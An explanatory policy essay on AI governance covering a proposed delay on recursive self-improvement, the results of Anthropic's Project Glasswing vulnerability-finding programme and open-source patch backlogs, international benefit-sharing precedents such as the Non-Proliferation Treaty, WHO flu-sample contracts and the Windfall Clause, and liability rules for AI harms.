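The speed limit concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law start with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security research, so protective work gets a short head start with each new model.

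Suppose an AI system could do all the research for its successor in 30 days. A developer could then go through about 12 generations in a year, but only three if it had to wait 90 days before each one. If the research took 300 days, the same wait would make each generation take only 30% longer. The rule therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, which gives people more chances to notice a problem before the next jump. But someone has to decide which research counts as safety work, and Anthropic makes that decision itself under its voluntary version of the rule.

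Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Amodei rejects a general halt as unworkable and undesirable. In early December 2026, OpenAI was training again, Anthropic's delay was still running, and the speed limit was only a proposal.

An American law also couldn't make Z.ai or Moonshot wait. Open-weight models are only months behind in cyber capabilities, and a long enough wait by American developers could use up much of that lead. The wait might also slow foreign developers, because some of them appear to learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

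## What did giving defenders early access achieve?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, offers some evidence about what defenders do with a *head start*, a period when they have a capability that most attackers don't. If GLM-5.3 is as close to Mythos Preview as Anthropic thinks, the head start lasted less than five months.

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it *differential access* when developers give defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than other people get. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security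 groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a possible flaw in a program that a hospital uses to transfer files. The program is *open-source*, meaning anyone can read and reuse its code, and a few volunteers maintain it. Someone has to verify that the flaw is real and report it to the volunteers, who then have to write and release a patch. The hospital is no safer until it installs that patch.

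Early access to a model mainly helps defenders find flaws faster. If maintainers each month can fix 10 flaws and already receive 20 reports, another 20 reports won't lead to more repairs, though they may help maintainers choose which flaws to fix first. Releasing a patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers, which puts users at risk until they install it.

Most security researchers practice *coordinated disclosure*, in which they report a flaw privately and give the maintainers time to fix it before publishing the details. By convention, they publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring a report, and the secrecy gives users a chance to update.

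Anthropic plans to shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default deadline of 30 days for flaws rated high or critical on a four-level severity scale, and 45 days for others. One reason to hurry is that somebody else may find the same flaw while the maintainers are working on it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

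But shorter deadlines are risky when maintainers are overloaded. If a project receives 40 serious reports at once and can fix ten a month, 30 flaws will still be unfixed at a 30-day deadline, compared with ten at a 90-day deadline. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and it may grant a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress.

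### What partners found in their own software

Anthropic reported in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

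The Mozilla result is especially useful because it is a count of repairs. Mozilla owns the code and employs people to fix it, so it could act on the findings without waiting for a volunteer. Firefox also normally updates itself, which makes getting the repairs to users easier.

Anthropic's October figure is much larger but gives less information about repairs. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That count includes flaws of any severity, whether or not anyone had patched them. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, had a serious rating by October.

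The 129,000 came from a survey of only some partners, and The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as expecting the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That multiple may be too high, because partners with impressive results may have been keener to answer the survey. Two partners may also have reported the same flaw, since partners could scan open-source programs. Still, even the surveyed total shows that the model found flaws much faster than anyone could expect volunteers to repair them.

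### What happened in open-source software

Anthropic publishes more about its own scans of open-source programs. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated as serious. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (91%) were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

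Later figures cover flaws of every severity. The table compares figures from Anthropic's public dashboard in May and November, except that the May number of candidates comes from Anthropic's update. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the other May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
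|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws also grew. Between May and November, the total number of reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and the number patched by about 530, or one patch for every six or seven reports. Anthropic probably sent more reports than this, because it removed duplicates from the total in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

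### Why VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes

In November, Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) called these results "a staggering failure". It compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, which gives a repair rate of 0.6%, but most of those findings were candidates that nobody had checked or reported. By Anthropic's count, 12% of reported flaws had been fixed.

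The 217 come from a public ledger where Anthropic records findings before it can safely describe them. Each entry contains a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. For most of these findings, which VulnCheck calls "made public", outsiders can see little more than a hash, a date, a status and a severity rating.

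Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives a breakdown of the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, with no fix marked | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches because it includes every reported flaw that maintainers have fixed in a release, whether or not they replied to the report. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, points out that VulnCheck used the smaller number and therefore got a worse rate. The two counts also grew at different rates. Between its September and November analyses, VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

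The larger figure is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. That is more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion because it publishes two very different counts. Garrity suspected in September that Anthropic had used AI to maintain the ledger and reviewed it too little. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

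The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are mostly evidence of poor sorting, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of its own findings. VulnCheck argues that they show other people finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before hearing from Anthropic are better evidence for that concern, though there are far fewer of them.

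### How many of the findings mattered?

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of them real. That rate may not hold for the 83% they didn't review. It also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the faulty code. A finding can therefore count as real without improving security.

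Claude also overrated the danger of many flaws. Garrity found that Claude considered 91.5% of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers serious, while the maintainers considered 51.3% serious.

The difference can cause a lot of work, as it did for the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. In November Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, sent them 45 reports of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck gave an early tally of 34, of which the maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet judged nine. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, later gave verdicts on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Only five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report recommended a change that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

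Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. 41 of the reports described something worth fixing, although 11 of those bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

The 11% confirmation rate for curl and the 94.2% rate from the outside firms are compatible because they measure different things. The firms checked whether a bug was real, whereas curl's maintainers checked whether it threatened security. OSS Scanner also leaves the checking to the maintainers who sign up for it. Curl's rate may not apply to the 680 other projects, but it shows that a finding can be valid without being a useful warning.

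### Why were there so few repairs?

In May Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and maintainers were still within the 90-day window. Some maintainers had probably released patches without an advisory, so Anthropic had to use Claude to look for them and may have missed a few. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, which it called a "genuine problem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

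The 90-day window can no longer explain most of the gap. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, three-fifths of those flaws would have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or bugs that didn't need fixing, and others may have been patched silently, but it would take a very large number of silent patches to close the gap.

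By October Anthropic was putting more emphasis on its own limits. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as being "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". This explains why tens of thousands of candidate flaws hadn't reached a maintainer, but not why about 4,460 reported flaws still had no known patch, since those were already with the maintainers.

Anthropic has tried to get around its own bottleneck by sending maintainers reports that no outside firm had checked, which may make the maintainers' bottleneck worse. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 went out this way. Some maintainers had asked for this, as curl's did when they joined OSS Scanner. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they then have to check the flaws as well as fix them.

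Maintainers of popular programs also receive reports from many other people with AI tools. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026), a collection of blog posts, describes how curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. The maintainers felt relieved and got back to work they had neglected. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports as public issues, giving up some secrecy so that anyone can help with them.

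Companies repairing their own code patch faster than open-source maintainers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial code scanner, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. By that point in May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says this is largely because volunteers have to work through coordinated disclosure, while a company can assign one of its own programmers to the repair.

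Checking reports carefully also seems to help get flaws fixed. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainers could reproduce, and that they have fixed 80% of them. These figures are KIberblick's own, and the maintainers may have had more time to spare. The 80% also amounts to only 96 repairs, compared with at least 629 from Anthropic's effort, which had a much lower repair rate. An organisation that wants the most repairs may therefore accept a low repair rate, but volunteers then spend time on reports that don't lead to repairs.

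Some of the newer support targets these later steps. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, on 25 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to read it. Stenberg found that a few of Anthropic's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human effort.

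### Are computers safer?

More patches are reaching users of commercial software. Anthropic's May update mentions a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and quotes Microsoft as expecting its releases to "continue trending larger for some time". Larger releases mean companies are fixing more known flaws, but we can't tell from them how many flaws remain. Some of the increase may also come from other AI tools.

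Each patch also has to reach the computers that need it. Stenberg describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's code library in a Windows system folder and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. The curl project may have fixed the library's flaws long before, but the power company remained exposed until it found out which application had installed the copy.

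Attacks would be a more direct measure of safety than patches. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of finding flaws early. Some of the flaws may also have been of little use to attackers. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how often attackers exploit similar flaws found by others, and how quickly users installed the patches in each case.

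The figure also leaves out flaws whose details are still secret and attacks that nobody has noticed. A count of exploited flaws does not show how much attackers rely on AI either, because an intruder who used GLM-5.3 to write an exploit may leave the same traces as one who wrote it by hand.

### What would have happened without Glasswing?

None of these numbers measures how much the head start itself achieved, because defenders would have found some of the flaws anyway. Stenberg thinks other people with AI models would probably have found the bugs that OSS Scanner reported. His *Daniel's week* (2026) recounts that in June a security engineer working with OpenAI listed 22 issues in curl, one of which the maintainers had confirmed as a vulnerability. The 2,100 repairs through Claude Security also came from a public model.

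Mozilla's results come closest to a comparison, because it searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview. The jump to 271 flaws is hard to explain if Mythos Preview was no better than Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may also have put more people and computing power into the later search, and the two searches covered different versions of Firefox.

Comparing the first 50 partners with the about 150 that got access roughly two months later would be a weak test of early access, because Anthropic didn't assign organisations to the two waves at random. The first wave included some of the world's largest technology companies, which differ from a water supplier in many ways besides their access to Mythos Preview. Two months is also a short time to observe a difference in successful attacks.

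A better test would use a model that attackers can download. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on old and new versions of programs that Glasswing partners maintain, and on similar programs whose maintainers had no early access. Suppose it finds 100 exploitable flaws in each group's April versions. In the August versions, it finds 40 in the partners' programs and 70 in the others. Ordinary work would then account for about 30 of the partners' 60 repairs, and early access for the other 30. Comparable programs would be hard to find because Anthropic chose its partners for their unusual importance. Some programs in the other group would also contain open-source components that a partner had helped to repair.

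## How can benefits be shared when access is restricted?

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, which left out nearly all of the world's hospitals and water utilities. A utility outside the programme still benefits when a partner repairs software the utility uses, but it has no say in which software gets repaired. Developers and governments can also share benefits deliberately. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things they could share: the resources for building AI systems, the use of finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

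### What spreads along with the benefit

| What the recipient gets | Example | Risk that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Means of building | Chips, training data, technical skills | The recipient can build dangerous models or leave out safeguards |
| Use of a finished system | A subsidised account | Misuse, and dependence on a supplier that can end the service |
| Proceeds | Cash, or shares in an AI company | Little direct spread of capability, but income that depends on AI companies' profits |

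Countries gain the most independence when they can build AI themselves. With its own chips and engineers, a country can build models for its own languages and crops, whereas most leading models work best in English. But the same chips can train a model that writes exploits. Sharing computing time in a data centre is safer than providing chips, because the data centre's owner can withdraw access. Chips are also of little use without skilled people, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that, in 2022, only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. They add that moving scarce chips away from leading developers could delay advances that would have reached poorer countries anyway.

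Letting others use a finished system spares them the cost of developing their own and lets the developer keep its controls in place. However, each new user might misuse the system, and honest users come to depend on the supplier. When the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 to foreigners in June 2026, customers everywhere lost access the same day. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to pressure weaker states into adopting policies against their own interests.

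When a capability is too dangerous to share, its benefits can be shared as money, which doesn't itself give recipients the capability, such as finding software flaws. Recipients can also spend the money on nurses or pumps if they need those more than AI. They could buy chips with it, though, so sharing money doesn't completely separate the benefits from the capability. Someone also has to choose whether to pay individuals or their governments. Foreigners who pay individuals directly are deciding how to allocate resources in another country, but a government may use the money for political ends.

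A developer can also share a protective result while keeping the capability to itself, as with the code scanners that return only a patch. The United States similarly shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

### The nuclear bargain

Countries need a reason to accept restrictions on a technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology, including lessons about incentives to participate.

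Almost every country has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they were to receive help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has provided real but modest help through its technical cooperation projects, which Dennis and colleagues mention as a precedent for building AI skills. These projects have helped hospitals treat cancer with radiation and farmers control pests by releasing sterile insects. The main fund relies on voluntary contributions, which came to roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s, or about €600,000 for each of about 150 countries. Only about 30 countries produce nuclear power, though many of the others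 couldn't afford a reactor or didn't want one.

The treaty calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but doesn't specify how much, by when or who pays, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken the promise. Supplier countries also held back the most sensitive technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers responded by forming a group to tighten export controls, especially on equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel.

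Some developing countries see these export limits as a breach of the bargain, while suppliers argue that the treaty's main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons. In 2008 the suppliers' group allowed civil nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty, so India received much of the reward meant for countries that renounce those weapons.

Very few members have gone on to build nuclear weapons. North Korea did, announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a weapon in 2006. It's hard to say how much the promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology contributed to this record, because many members also had American protection or feared that their neighbours would arm if they did.

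The nuclear bargain was easiest to keep where a benefit could be separated from the dangerous technology. A hospital can use a radiotherapy machine without learning to enrich uranium. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to societies that can't build their own. More speculatively, the paper suggests that giving states legitimate access could reduce instability between them. For dangerous capabilities, the Collaborative would have to find a similar way to separate the benefit from the danger, such as a service that provides fixes for software vulnerabilities but never provides exploits.

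### The influenza bargain

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, countries sent samples for free to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). In early 2007 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed dozens of people, stopped sending them. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and didn't expect to be able to afford that vaccine. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians.

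WHO's members took four years to agree on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Since 2011, a company that wants samples from the network has had to sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker picks at least two commitments from a list, which includes:

- donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic;
- reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

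WHO can negotiate the percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, initially about $28 million a year. By the early 2020s, more than a dozen manufacturers had signed contracts, giving WHO a claim on roughly a tenth of future pandemic vaccine production.

Suppose manufacturers make 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic. A tenth of that would be 400 million, enough for 200 million people at two doses each. That is a small part of the population of poorer countries, but it could cover their health workers. The contracts promise a share of vaccine as it leaves the factory, and this timing matters as much as the quantity. In the 2009 pandemic, wealthy countries had reserved most of the early supply, and donations reached poorer countries late. No influenza pandemic has occurred since the framework began, so nobody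 knows whether governments would let manufacturers export the promised doses in an emergency.

These contracts are much more precise than the nuclear promise. Indonesia also had virus samples that vaccine makers needed again with every new strain. A country without an AI industry has less leverage. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading AI states may want other countries' help with export controls, security measures and safety standards. Those countries could trade that help, but a developer can build its next model without it.

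The framework also has a gap. If a laboratory publishes a virus's genetic sequence, a company can often develop a vaccine without requesting a physical sample, and so without signing the contract. Countries are now arguing over this problem for other diseases. WHO reports that its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, including at least 10% as a donation. The agreement leaves the detailed rules to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

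In July 2026 the negotiators again failed to reach consensus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries wanted to let people use genetic sequences anonymously. Anonymous access would be quick and convenient for researchers, but WHO can't hold a company to a contract if it doesn't know that the company used the data.

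Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) describes some convergence in September, though the draft still had not settled whether the annex would exclude influenza viruses. After another round of negotiations in November, members aimed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

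Open-weight AI models create the same difficulty as published sequences. A developer can attach conditions to a hosted model, but it can't collect a contribution from an anonymous user who has already downloaded the weights.

### The Windfall Clause

A contract can also commit a company to sharing money it hasn't earned yet. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Companies would sign before they had a serious prospect of earning such profits, when the expected cost of the promise is low.

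The proposed rates work like income tax brackets, except that the brackets depend on a company's profit as a share of world output. The table applies them to the paper's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
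| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. It always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more. Companies with smaller profits owe very little under the clause. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1% of the last $80 billion, or $800 million.

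O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing would cost a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they get an expected cost of roughly $650 million in 2010 dollars. The result is sensitive to the discount rate, and exactly 10% gives closer to $1 billion. They compare the $650 million with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the first figure covers every future payment and the second covers one year.

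The low expected cost also matters legally. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interests, but courts judge their decisions by what they could expect at the time. The paper compares the clause to stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that didn't make them excessive in 2005. Dennis and colleagues are less confident, because the obligation could still outweigh any benefit to the company's reputation.

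Enforcement is a more serious problem. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary that hasn't signed, or spend so much on data centres that it reports little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this, but concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its promise. A company earning nearly 2% of world output could pay for decades of litigation. Its home government might also prefer to keep the money in the country.

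One concern is that a company can renegotiate a commitment to share its profits once large profits look plausible, as OpenAI's history shows. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Those shares may turn out to be worth more or less than the original promise.

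Another objection is that elected governments should tax windfall profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and the clause could reduce what a company owes if its taxes are already high. But they argue that persuading a few companies is easier than passing a major tax reform, and that a private fund can pay people in any country. Governments are less generous abroad, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

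### Public wealth funds

A government that owns shares in AI companies doesn't have to wait for an extraordinary profit. Several proposals for public funds that would hold such shares appeared in the United States in 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, suggested, among other policies, a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* objected that people need healthcare, food and housing that don't depend on the stock market.

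In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a more specific idea, in which OpenAI would give the US government a 5% stake in the company. *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, so the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive about $9 a year.

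Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, payable in shares to a sovereign wealth fund (Fortune, 2026). His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay each person just over $1,000 a year if the fund paid out 5%. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to such a fund, according to another Fortune (2026) article.

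The $7 trillion estimate relies on current share prices, which might fall if investors expected the government to take half of each company. A 5% payment would also require large profits or steady sales of shares. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money.

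Public ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest, because it loses money when it restricts a company it partly owns. If blocking a dangerous release reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by 2%, the public would lose $140 billion on paper. Sanders instead sees ownership as a means of control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. This would work only if the commission cared more about preventing harm than about the size of the yearly payment.

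Very little of this has become law. President Trump ordered officials to plan a US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration has since taken stakes in companies such as Intel. Congress hasn't passed Sanders's bill, and no national AI fund pays Americans a dividend.

The bill also wouldn't pay anyone outside the United States. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version, in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends across borders. The shares would tend to gain value as AI companies did, and so perhaps as AI disrupted more people's jobs.

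### Shared computing power

Governments have done more to share computing power than to share profits. The US National AI Research Resource gives academic researchers access to computers, Britain has a similar programme, and the European Union funds shared supercomputers. In 2025 California passed a law that set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though building it needs further funding. Dennis and colleagues point out that most such schemes serve researchers in wealthy countries.

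One proposal is for states to pool computers internationally, much as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN. Users would apply for computing time, and the pool could favour projects that help poorer countries. It could also refuse dangerous projects and withdraw access from users who break the rules, which the seller of a chip can't do.

So far, international support has been small. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. By comparison, Google spent an estimated $191 million on computing power to train Gemini Ultra. Eight million dollars can still pay for many people to use or adapt existing models, which is what most countries need. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) finds that systematic mechanisms for sharing AI's benefits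 are still missing.

### Is cheap access for everyone enough?

Perhaps the best way to distribute AI's benefits is to sell good products cheaply to everybody. A shopkeeper who would pay $50 a month for an AI bookkeeper but gets one for $5 gains $45 of value each month, without any fund or treaty. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts this passive spread through markets with deliberate sharing.

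Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that markets will make deliberate sharing unnecessary. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models has fallen quickly. Most people don't need to build a model to benefit from one. If negotiators spend three years designing a subsidy, the product may already be cheap when they finish.

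A low price doesn't help people who can't get online. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study there found that 47% of city residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents.

Prices that seem low in rich countries can also be high elsewhere. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan with fewer features, starting in India in August 2025.

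Even free access doesn't give users a share of the profits or a say in how the system works. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a UN University report, notes that no AI system has formally qualified as a digital public good under the existing certification standard. Its foreword also says that what benefits the public in one country may not benefit it in another. And a translator who loses her job to AI may gain much less from cheap translation than her former customers do.

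Cheap general access is still a good way to share the benefits of a tutoring or translation model, which most people can use without endangering anyone. It doesn't work for the flaw-finding model, because the extortionist would get it too. Suppose a donor has $10 million to protect 500 water utilities in a poor country. It could give each utility $20,000 in credits for the model, but a utility without an engineer couldn't use them. The donor could instead pay 100 local engineers $50,000 a year for two years. Each engineer could look after five utilities and install the patches that result from the developer's own scans.

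## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Engineers and patches won't stop every attack. If an extortionist uses the flaw-finding model to shut down a water utility, the utility and its customers bear the cost unless the law makes someone else pay. A legal duty to compensate others for harm is called *liability*, and some liability rules encourage prevention more strongly than others.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

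In the earlier example with invented numbers, tighter permissions cost the developer $3 million and reduced the expected loss from $10 million to $2.5 million. The table shows what the developer can expect to pay under different rules if every victim sues and wins the full amount the rule allows.

| Rule | Without the permissions | With the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $3 million |
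| Negligence | $10 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5.5 million |

Under *negligence*, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Courts often compare what a precaution costs with the harm it would prevent. Tighter permissions cost far less than the harm they would prevent, so a developer that skips them is negligent, while one that adopts them owes nothing for the remaining $2.5 million. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

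Both rules make the permissions worth buying, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to sell the model. If sales bring in $4 million before these costs, the developer makes $1 million under negligence and loses $1.5 million under strict liability. Not selling the model because of that loss is the right result if nobody else benefits from it. But if hospitals gain far more from the model than they pay for it, strict liability could keep a product off the market even though it does more good than harm.

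Strict liability also rewards a developer for inventing precautions that no court knows about. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to identify something the developer should have done, which is difficult when only the developer understands its systems. Industry promises can help define reasonable care. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments like those in the September White House accord can shape expectations even for companies that didn't sign.

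*Product liability* covers harm from defective products. In Britain, an injured consumer must prove that the product was defective, but not that the producer acted unreasonably, as Weightmans' *Product Liability Shake Up On The Horizon* (2026) explains. Parliament passed this law after the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug caused severe birth defects. One reason for the law was that manufacturers can spread losses through insurance or prices, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). A producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In the United States, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which makes design cases similar to negligence cases.

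This gives a developer a reason to test its product and fix known faults before selling it. But every AI model makes mistakes, so courts will have to decide which mistakes count as defects.

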